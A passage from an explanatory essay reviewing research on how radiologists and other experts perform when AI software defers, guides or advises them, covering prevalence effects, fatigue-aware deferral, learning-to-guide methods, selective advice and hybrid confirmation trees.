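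Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session, so that half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

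The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was real work and the other was obviously a study. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference in results smaller. That is reasonable, but people in a study may also search harder because they know somebody is checking.

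Researchers explain the effect by separating how well people can tell two classes apart from how readily they choose one of them. Let $H$ be the share of targets that a person calls targets, $F$ the share of non-targets that she also calls targets, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Her *discrimination* $d'$ and her *criterion* $c$ are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

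An expert with a high criterion needs strong evidence before she calls something a target. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people raised their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so the true average may be lower.

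The galaxy results partly fit this pattern, because participants could tell the galaxies apart about equally well in all three groups. With smooth galaxies as the targets, the averages in the table give a discrimination of about 1.4 for the control group, 1.4 for the group shown 90% smooth galaxies and 1.2 for the group shown 10%. But participants' criterion shifted in the opposite direction from the pattern, from 0.1 in the control group to 0.4 when smooth galaxies were common and −0.2 when they were rare. They became more willing to report smooth galaxies when these were rare, whereas people searching for weapons or tumours become less willing to report a rare target.

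### Feedback can reverse the effect

The likely reason is that the participants got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that criterion shifts were much larger in studies that told people after every answer whether it was right. Someone who is repeatedly told that her "no target" answers are right learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, she may suspect that she is overlooking targets and start to accept weaker evidence. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In the standard experiment, people judge whether dots are blue or purple, and as blue dots become rare, they begin to call some purple dots blue. This explanation fits the galaxy results at least as well as the test-taker's effect does, and it doesn't require streaks to play a part.

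Experts respond to feedback too. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 21 medical professionals and 25 novices looked for abnormal blood cells. They weren't told that the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during the task. With feedback after each answer, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group's reluctance changed significantly.

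The results when abnormal cells became common again are more relevant to deferral. Some participants did the feedback half first, ending with 20% abnormal cells, and then began the half without feedback at 50%. These participants, including the professionals, kept the cautious criterion they had just learned for the whole of that block. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that people stayed more cautious after a block of rare targets with feedback. An expert whose software suddenly starts removing normal cases could likewise apply habits from ordinary work to a list with a higher share of abnormal cases.

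Lyu and colleagues point out that many hospital laboratories already work this way. An automated analyser screens the blood samples first, so disease is more common in the samples technologists see, and more common still in those that reach the pathologist. Everyone involved may know that disease is rarer in the full set of samples.

### What removing normal scans does to a radiologist

When the machine clears scans it judges normal, disease becomes more common among the scans left for the radiologist. If she adapts, she should lower her criterion for recall, find a larger share of the cancers and recall more healthy women. The extra detections would partly make up for the cancers the machine clears, but the extra recalls would use up some of the time the divided workflow saves. If she doesn't adapt, her accuracy on a given scan stays the same. The galaxy experiment raises a worse possibility,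 that she becomes more reluctant to report disease because she seems to be reporting it too often. This seems unlikely in screening, because radiologists know that nearly all the women are healthy, and that remains true of the deferred cases.

The size of the change also matters. In the example with 10,000 scans, deferral raises the share of cancers from 1% to 2.4%, and Evans and colleagues considered a rise from 0.3% to 1% too small to matter. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about 0.05 standard deviations more for each additional percentage point of difference in prevalence. At that rate, the shift in the screening example would be less than 0.1. For the chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, it would be 0.5 to 0.7, which could noticeably change what a doctor reports. These estimates are rough because the studies compared target shares that differed by at least 25 percentage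 points.

Radiologists can read the same images differently when they are told to expect more disease. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reanalyses two experiments by Reed and colleagues, in which 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them normal. They spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 9 abnormal ones, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22. Lyu and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Littlefair and colleagues gave groups of radiologists different information about how common disease was in the same X-rays. Sensitivity didn't change significantly, but specificity fell. A hospital that tells radiologists that software has removed the easy cases could therefore get slower reading and more false alarms without finding more disease.

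The closest test with mammograms is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Breast radiologists working in pairs reread the mammograms of 758 women from routine screening at a Stockholm hospital, half of whom had cancer, and settled doubtful cases by discussion. The original readers had found 61% of the cancers. Rereading without AI, radiologists found 81%, but their specificity was 67%, compared with 98% in routine screening. (The paper prints a count beside the 98% that works out at 85%, which would still mean a large drop.) When radiologists read the same mammograms again at least six weeks later with the findings of an AI system, specificity rose to 86% and the share of cancers found fell to 75%.

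The prevalence effect predicts a change in this direction, and the change is large. But half of these women had cancer, about twenty times the share in the example's deferred scans, and the second reading took place in a study, as with Evans and colleagues. Both experiments support the view that more disease in the list leads to more recalls and fewer misses. They can't show how large the change would be in a real screening programme, where the list contains two or three cancers per hundred scans.

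A radiologist in such a programme also gets one-sided feedback, because she hears about her recalls long before she hears about the cancers she missed. She would probably adapt to the new mix of cases gradually, as more of her recalls turned out to be justified.

### Tired experts and fading skills

Radiologists' accuracy varies during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites two studies of this. In one, 197 radiologists read mammograms with a specificity of 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. In the other, trainee radiologists' performance fell over each working day, partly recovered after the midday break, and recovered less towards the end of the week.

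Neither study compared a list of difficult cases with a mixed one, so the idea that deferred cases are especially tiring remains a plausible guess. Easy cases may give an expert short rests, but a long run of them can also dull her attention. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy didn't change over the 150 deferred images, though the task took only about ten minutes. Fatigue also depends largely on how the hospital uses the time it saves. A radiologist who reads 40 deferred scans instead of 100 mixed ones may well end the day fresher. If the hospital instead gives her 100 deferred scans from a larger region, she reads as many scans as before, without the quick ones.

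The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

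The doctors were experienced, so a drop of six points within months is worrying. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. The result is also limited as evidence about deferral, because the software helps doctors with the search itself, and they may stop looking as carefully because they expect a box to appear on the screen. An expert who receives deferred cases under selective automation has to search every image herself without this help, so she keeps practising the skill that the colonoscopy doctors seem to have lost. The finding applies more directly to selective advice, or to any design that shows the expert the machine's output on most cases.

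Deferral takes away practice with ordinary cases. In breast screening, the radiologist still sees mostly healthy women, but only those whose scans the software flagged as suspicious. After a few years of reading such scans, a radiologist's idea of a normal breast might shift. Trainees would be more vulnerable because they have yet to learn what normal looks like. The studies described here didn't measure this effect. If a hospital already audits the software by mixing a random sample of cleared scans into radiologists' lists, the audit would also keep them in practice.

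### People who did better on deferred cases

People can also benefit when an AI selects their cases. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer and colleagues, 2023), cited by Pesenti and colleagues, reports an experiment comparing people who worked on images an AI had delegated to them with people who worked on randomly chosen images. Those given the delegated images performed better, were more satisfied with the task and were more confident in their ability to do it.

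The better performance doesn't show that delegation made people more capable, because a good deferral policy sends them the images they are likely to get right. They would score higher even if they treated each image as before. Pesenti and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every group's images from the same pools. The gains in satisfaction and confidence are harder to dismiss, because a person who feels useful may keep concentrating for longer. They also count against the gloomier view of an expert who gets only the cases the AI leaves, at least when the policy chooses cases that suit her. A confidence threshold ignores what she is good at, so it might not have the same effect.

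### Policies that follow a changing expert

Some newer methods drop the assumption that the expert stays the same. Mou and colleagues let her accuracy depend on the time $t$ as well as on the case, so that the machine defers when

$$p_h(x, t) \ge p_f(x).$$

If the expert has only a small advantage on a case, the method can then send it to her in the morning but leave it with the machine in the afternoon. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each point in a session. Another uses a network with a memory, whose inputs include whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known answer.

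Mou and colleagues simulated image classification with experts whose accuracy was based on the records of three real annotators. The new methods raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the annotators' actual answers, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance. The methods also did better in a simulation with chest X-rays, but for that one they had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the differences between methods visible.

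Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the expert's accuracy depend on her workload, which the policy itself controls. A counter $\rho$ goes up by one with every deferred case and stays the same when the machine decides. Accuracy first improves as she warms up, then falls along the curve

$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{low}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{low}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_0)}},$$

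where $\rho_0$ is the workload at which she has lost half of what she will eventually lose, and $k$ sets how suddenly it happens. In one of their examples, accuracy peaks at 95% and sinks towards 50%, with $k = 0.09$. Twenty cases before the midpoint, this expert is right 89% of the time, and twenty cases after it only 56%.

Each deferral now leaves the expert more tired for later cases, so the policy has to plan ahead. It may leave the AI a case on which the expert is slightly better so that she is fresh for one on which she is much better. Zhang and colleagues train the policy by trial and error on simulated working sessions, with limits on how many cases it may defer. They report higher accuracy than existing methods at the same coverage, including with simulated experts whose fatigue followed a pattern not used in training. However, all their experts tire according to the kind of curve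 the method assumes, so the test favours the method. The counter also rises as much for an easy case as for a hard one, so the model can't represent any extra fatigue from difficult cases.

The two methods need different data. Zhang and colleagues take the shape of the fatigue curve from psychological research and don't fit it to each user. Mou and colleagues' method needs many past decisions with known answers from every part of the session. While the system is running, it can learn how the expert is doing only from deferred cases that someone has since verified. In their image tests, leaving out this feedback made results at most 0.4 points worse as long as the expert followed her usual pattern. The feedback mattered more when she had an unexpectedly bad spell. In breast screening, the system would have to work largely without this feedback because answers come late.

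Tracking the expert's performance also creates new problems. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't detect when she has recovered, and that an employer could misuse the records to monitor staff. The machine also takes over more cases when the expert seems tired. Under selective automation, more patients towards the end of a shift therefore get a decision that no human has checked, for reasons unrelated to their scans.

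Neither method accounts for the mix of cases, which had the clearest effect in the galaxy experiment. This is hard to do because the policy determines the mix, the mix changes the expert's accuracy on each class, and her accuracy determines the best policy. Developers would need to see the same expert, or at least similar ones, read the same cases in lists with different mixes. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest a much easier measure, telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They didn't test it, and the experiments on radiologists' expectations suggest that it could have side effects.

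## Other ways to combine expert and machine

A hospital that accepts the objections to separation needs another way to use its software. The alternatives differ in whether an expert sees every case, whether she gets help with the hard ones, how much she has to read, and whether they have been tested with real experts. Most do better than separation on the first two points by giving her more to read, but there is little evidence from real experts.

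### Guidance instead of decisions

Banerjee and colleagues propose *learning to guide*, in which a model writes a short text about each case and the expert decides. For a chest X-ray, the text might mention an enlarged heart or fluid at the base of a lung. Existing models that write X-ray reports learn by imitating radiologists' reports, but a text can resemble a good report and still leave out a detail the doctor needs. Banerjee and colleagues therefore developed SLOG, an algorithm that tunes such a model according to how good the resulting decisions are.

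Rating decisions is expensive, because somebody has to read the guidance and decide before there is anything to rate. SLOG needs ratings for only a small share of the cases:

1. A *vision-language model*, which takes an image and produces text, learns to describe X-rays.
2. The model writes guidance for a limited set of X-rays. An expert decides with its help, and each decision gets a quality rating between 0 and 1 for each of $d$ conditions.
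3. A second model, the *surrogate*, learns to predict these ratings from the image and the guidance. Training minimises the cross-entropy between predicted and actual ratings, a standard measure of how far apart they are.
4. The vision-language model trains further on many X-rays without ratings, and the surrogate scores its guidance.

If $\gamma$ is the vision-language model, $z$ a numerical summary of its guidance for image $x$, and $s(x,z)_i$ the surrogate's score for condition $i$, the last step minimises

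$$\text{CE}(\gamma, D_{\text{train}}) - \frac{\lambda}{|D_{\text{tune}}|} \sum_{(x,z) \in D_{\text{tune}}} \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} s(x,z)_i .$$

The first term measures how far the model's text differs from radiologists' descriptions in the training set $D_{\text{train}}$. The second is the average predicted quality of decisions on the tuning set $D_{\text{tune}}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the first term, the model could learn to write nonsense that scores well on the second.

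In the evaluation, a neural network made the decisions instead of a doctor. It used the X-ray and the guidance to mark each of 14 findings as present, absent or unclear. The table shows its results, in percent, with guidance from three versions of the model. *Precision* is the share of reported findings that are actually present, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is high only if both are high.

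| Guidance from | Surrogate's score | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the original model | 0.20 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| the model after more training on reports | 0.31 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 26.2 |
| the model after SLOG | 4.26 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 27.4 |

The surrogate's score rose more than tenfold, but SLOG trains the model to raise it. (The ratings run from 0 to 1, so 4.26 must be on some other scale.) The decisions were only about one F1 point better than after equally long training without the surrogate. Even with SLOG's guidance, the simulated doctor missed 71% of the findings, including every pneumonia and every fracture. The experiment also had no condition without guidance, so it can't show that guidance helps.

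Tuning a model for each task takes a lot of computing power. In *MedGellan*, Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2025) instead prompted a general language model, Llama 3 70B, to write guidance from the notes that emergency staff take when a patient arrives and from the radiology report. Four language models, including Llama 3 70B, then played the physician and predicted broad groups of diagnoses for 1,366 hospital admissions. With guidance, Llama 3 70B's sensitivity was 40%, compared with 27% when it read the notes and report itself, but its precision fell from 72% to 65%.

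The simulated physicians in this experiment saw the guidance but not the documents. A real physician working this way would save time, but she would be unlikely to notice an error in the guidance, so her oversight would be weaker than if she read the record and saw a plain prediction. The language models also seem to have handled raw records poorly. Three of the four did worse with both documents than with the arrival notes alone, and I would not expect that of a physician.

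### A shortlist with arguments for and against

Guidance that covers every possible finding can be too long to be useful. ConfGuide, which Banerjee and colleagues presented in April 2026, therefore starts by shortening the list. A classifier gives each of the 14 findings a probability, and the findings above a threshold of $1 - \lambda$ form the shortlist. The method for setting the threshold, *conformal risk control*, keeps the average error on new cases below a chosen limit, as long as they resemble the cases used to set it. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the share of the true findings in X-ray $i$ that the shortlist misses. With $n$ X-rays whose answers are known and a limit of $\alpha$, the method takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

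$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha .$$

The added 1 stands for an imaginary extra X-ray on which the shortlist misses everything, which provides a safety margin.

Banerjee and colleagues set the limit at 0.45, so the shortlist may miss up to 45% of an X-ray's true findings on average, which is surprisingly high for a system meant to prevent missed disease. A limit between 0.10 and 0.15 would have left an average of 11.6 of the 14 findings on the list, barely shortening it, while 0.45 left 7.3. They chose 0.45 because the error rate barely changed around that value, so small errors in calibration would matter little. On 500 test X-rays, the false negative rate was 0.43, within the limit. Nearly half of the missed findings were medical devices such as tubes, so the figures for disease are better, but the shortlist still left out 38 of 151 enlarged hearts.

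A vision-language model then writes reasons for and against each finding on the shortlist, and the doctor decides using the image and these arguments. Two general models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-8B, took the doctor's role. The table shows their results in percent, pooled over all findings.

| Who decided, and with what | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (every shortlisted finding counts as present) | 24.9 | 65.0 | 36.1 |
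| GPT-4o-mini with the image | 40.8 | 55.6 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini with the image and arguments | 44.3 | 59.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the image | 32.0 | 62.6 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with the image and arguments | 41.1 | 60.6 | 48.9 |

When the simulated doctors checked the shortlist against the image, F1 rose by 6 to 11 points over the shortlist alone. Giving them the arguments as well added another 4 to 7 points. Common findings dominate these figures, and when all 14 findings count equally, the arguments added less than one point.

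The shortlist included pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, for 8 of the 9 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 89%. With the arguments, both simulated doctors rejected all eight, so sensitivity fell to 0. The arguments were probably not the main cause, because GPT-4o-mini had also rejected all eight from the image alone, and Qwen3-VL-8B had accepted only two. The shortlist was not very informative for this condition, since it listed pneumothorax for about 310 of the 500 X-rays.

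The results for edema, fluid in the lung tissue, are stronger evidence against showing the arguments. The shortlist included 63 of the 78 true cases, and both simulated doctors accepted all 63 when they saw only the image. When they also saw the arguments, one accepted 31 and the other 44.

The classifier ruled out about half of the 14 findings on each X-ray by itself. The simulated doctors, and the two clinicians in a small pilot, decided the rest and could not review the findings it had removed. Responsibilities are therefore still separated, but within a single image. A hospital could let the doctor report anything she sees, but a list of seven findings would still draw her attention away from the other seven. The pilot covered only 15 decisions from each clinician, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they need a much larger study.

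### Why a description can also anchor

Automation bias can occur even when a person makes every decision. In the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Banerjee and colleagues write that learning to guide prevents this bias because the expert makes every decision "by construction". But marks on an image are a form of guidance, and a written description could also lead experts to miss whatever it leaves out. SLOG omits details by design, because it trains the model to concentrate on what matters for the decision, even though the model may then overlook less important details.

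Descriptions also often contain the answer. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, SLOG's guidance describes the heart size as "mildly enlarged" and attributes cloudy patches to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. An enlarged heart and atelectasis are both among the 14 findings the doctor is supposed to judge. Under the MedGellan prompt, the model must not give a final diagnosis but should use phrases such as "high likelihood of X", which a busy physician would probably read as a diagnosis.

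SLOG's training may even encourage guidance that states the decision. The surrogate's score rises when the guidance leads to right decisions, and stating the decision is the simplest way to achieve that. Only the first term of the formula restrains this, by keeping the text close to radiologists' own descriptions, but those also name conditions.

ConfGuide presents both sides to reduce anchoring. This may help, since a reason against a finding gives the doctor something to check. The edema results suggest that presenting both sides can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, although language models may respond to arguments very differently from radiologists.

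To measure directly how strongly guidance anchors experts, researchers could give them guidance with deliberate errors and omissions, then compare their decisions with those they make unaided and those they make when shown a plain prediction. The evaluations of SLOG, MedGellan and ConfGuide included no such test, so it is unknown whether guidance anchors experts less than a prediction does. It could anchor them just as much, or even more, because a fluent paragraph about a patient's lungs may be more persuasive than a number.

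### Deferring a case together with reasons

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, point out that learning to guide leaves doctors with all the work. They propose *guided deferral*, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to the doctor with an explanation. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, this is the design in which the expert gets the deferred cases with the machine's assessment.

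The system is a language model that reads written reports of spinal MRI scans and looks for three kinds of narrowing at six places in the lower spine. If $p$ is its estimated probability that a narrowing is present, its confidence is $2|p - 0.5|$, and it defers the cases with the lowest confidence to an expert. For each of these cases, the expert sees the model's best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against, its conclusion and its probability. In one example, the report described a narrowed opening that was squeezing a nerve. The model gave this as its reason for the diagnosis and put the probability at 60%. Its only reason against was that the report didn't use the medical term.

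Strong and colleagues tested the guidance on 20 researchers with biomedical training, none of them a spine specialist, using the 30 test cases the model was least certain about. Participants answered each case first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. They could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than either they or the model had done alone. They could also tell, to some extent, correct guidance from incorrect guidance.

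This is encouraging because people in the fact-checking experiment gained almost nothing from uncertain assessments without reasons. But the pilot can't show that the reasons made the difference. The questions were yes-or-no, so anyone who saw guidance knew that the model disagreed, and "the model disagrees, please check" might have worked as well. Participants could also check the guidance against the written report, which is easier than checking a claim about a faint shadow. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the guidance. If deferred cases arrived with the guidance attached, doctors would see it before answering, and Strong and colleagues want them to be taught about anchoring.

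Guided deferral addresses only the criticism that experts get no help. The 30 deferred cases were about 5% of the test set, and the model would have decided the other 95% without an expert, so a hospital would still need the same audits of the cases the model decides.

### Advice that depends on the expert

Some systems leave every decision to the expert but advise her only in some cases. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), a person first makes her own prediction, and a policy then determines whether she sees the algorithm's. The policy was trained on 6,250 earlier predictions by other people to identify when the algorithm's prediction was likely to be closer to the truth than the person's.

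Noti and Chen asked 1,096 online workers, not judges, to estimate the risk that a defendant would break the conditions of pretrial release. Each worker assessed 50 defendants. The score for each prediction was 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scored 1.

| Group | Average score | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.719 | – |
| Advice every time, after the first prediction | 0.770 | 31% |
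| Advice when the policy expects it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Advice exactly when the algorithm is closer to the truth | 0.825 | 72% |

The policy showed advice for only 37% of the predictions, but people accepted it more than twice as often as when they always saw it. One likely reason is that seeing advice now meant that their first prediction probably needed correcting. The last row is an upper limit that no real system could reach, because the policy there knew the outcomes. Its score is better than the roughly 0.80 that the algorithm achieved alone, so human judgment could improve on the algorithm's results.

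Selective advice also changed the kinds of errors participants made. Compared with constant advice, it cut the share of harmless defendants rated as risky from 38% to 23% but raised the false negative rate from 42% to 51%. If 30 of every 100 defendants break their conditions, as in the original data, participants would wrongly rate about 11 fewer people as risky and miss about three more who break their conditions. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one weighs the harm of needless detention against that of a crime. In cancer screening, a rise of nine or ten points in the false negative rate would be unacceptable.

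Noti and Chen's policy avoids one problem of deferral. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians seem to have taken a lack of advice from the model as a sign that nothing was wrong, and left out treatments. Under Noti and Chen's policy, people answer first, so a lack of advice can't affect that answer, though it could make them overconfident about similar cases later.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, take the expert's effort into account as well. When advice contradicts her, she has to spend time working out who is right, and if this happens too often she may start to ignore the software. Let $y_i$ be the right answer for case $i$, $h_i$ her own decision, and $\hat{y}_i$ the advice, or her own decision if there is none. If $p_i$ is the chance that she would accept contradicting advice and $\alpha$ is the cost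 of each contradiction, their algorithm looks for a set of if-then rules that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \big( p_i \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne y_i] + \alpha \, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \ne h_i] \big).$$

The software gives advice only if a rule covers the case and the expert is at least 50% likely to accept it. This saves effort, but people tend to reject advice when they feel confident, so the software would often give no advice when an expert is confident and wrong, which is when she is least likely to find the error herself. Wolczynski and colleagues tested the method only with simulated people.

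An expert who always sees the machine's advice could also learn when to trust it. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show mathematically that this is easier when the machine's confidence is *aligned* with hers, meaning that a finding never becomes less likely as either of them becomes more confident that it is present. Suppose she has 5 levels of confidence and the machine has 10. She may have to learn the best decision for each of the 50 combinations, but if the two are aligned, she only has to learn one threshold on the machine's confidence for each of her 5 levels. The theory assumes she finds out the right answer after every case, but a radiologist who reads screening mammograms does not.

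### Two independent judgements and a tiebreaker

The *hybrid confirmation tree* avoids anchoring by hiding the machine's answer from the people who judge the case. One person and the machine each produce an answer independently. If the answers match, that answer is final, and if they differ, a second person decides the case. Every final answer therefore comes from at least one person who hasn't seen the machine's.

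If people are right with probability $p_H$, the machine with probability $p_M$, and their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$p_H \, p_M + p_H (1 - p_M)\, p_H + (1 - p_H)\, p_M \, p_H .$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. With doctors who are right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote of three doctors. A second doctor reads 29% of the cases, so the tree averages 1.29 human readings per case. The majority vote averages 2.32, even if the third doctor reads only when the first two disagree.

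The advantage of the hybrid confirmation tree shrinks when people and the machine make the same mistakes, because a shared mistake is accepted without further review. A machine that is much more accurate than the people also does better alone. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the doctors 80%, the tree is right 94.4% of the time. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to six sets of existing human and machine judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

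A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with ordinary advice on ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, including those of dermatologists and of doctors looking for lesions during colonoscopy. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by 4.45 points overall. Compared with advice that came with an explanation, it was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were on fake hotel reviews, which people alone recognised only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

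The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree. The table shows how often each arrangement then produced the right answer.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the AI's answer and may change hers | 34% | 80% |
| A second person settles it | 71% | 47% |

People who saw advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. This is the opposite of automation bias, perhaps partly because participants in some of these studies had answered before they saw the advice. A second person has no earlier answer to defend and sided with the AI much more often. As a result, the tree gained about eight points in the first column and lost about four in the second. For the same reason, the tree did nearly 12 points worse on the cases the AI got wrong. If those cases came mostly from one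 group of patients, that group would be worse off with the tree than with advice, even though the average improved.

Part of the tree's advantage probably comes from the extra person. The first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and a second person judged each of these cases, while the advice condition used one person per case. A fairer comparison would give the advised person a second human opinion equally often.

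The results also come from recombining old judgements rather than running the tree as a live workflow. The tiebreakers in the calculation had judged ordinary cases, whereas a real tiebreaker would know that every case she received was in dispute. The wildlife experiment showed that a notice of this kind can change how well people do. She would also be deciding the hardest cases without help, which Banerjee and colleagues criticise. Berger and colleagues suggest giving this role to the most experienced staff. In their data, a strong tiebreaker raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points compared with advice, depending on how good the first person was, while a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3 points.

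### Comparing the workload

The table compares the arrangements, using the earlier example in which a machine clears 6,000 of 10,000 mammograms. The figure for the confirmation tree uses the range of disagreement in the ten datasets. The last column lists who tested each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Expert sees every case | Help on hard cases | Human readings | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
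| Selective automation | no | none | 4,000 | lay fact-checkers |
| Guided deferral | no | reasons and a probability | 4,000 | 20 researchers from other specialties |
| Learning to guide | yes | a description or arguments | 10,000 | two clinicians, 15 decisions each |
| Advice after a first answer | yes | a prediction, if likely to help | 10,000 | 1,096 online workers |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | yes | a second person | 12,200 to 14,900 | old judgements, some by doctors |

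Learning to guide loses the saving in readings, which is the main reason hospitals want to divide the cases. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that it demands more mental effort than deferral and argue that deferral isn't safe enough to be an option, but reducing effort was one of their aims for a human-machine team. The division in the example removes 60% of the readings. If every mammogram took equally long to read, guidance would have to cut the average reading time by 60% to save as much. That seems unlikely, since the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues took 4% longer when they saw predictions, and guidance takes longer to read than a number. ConfGuide's prompt specifies two or three sentences on each side of each finding, which at 7.3 findings is 29 to 44 sentences per X-ray.

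Whether the confirmation tree saves or adds work depends on current practice. European breast screening already uses two readers, so 10,000 mammograms take 20,000 readings, and the tree would save at least a quarter of those readings. Breast radiologists already consider a similar proposal acceptable, in which software replaces one of the two readers. In a department where one radiologist reads each chest X-ray, the tree would add thousands of readings to a workload that is already too large.
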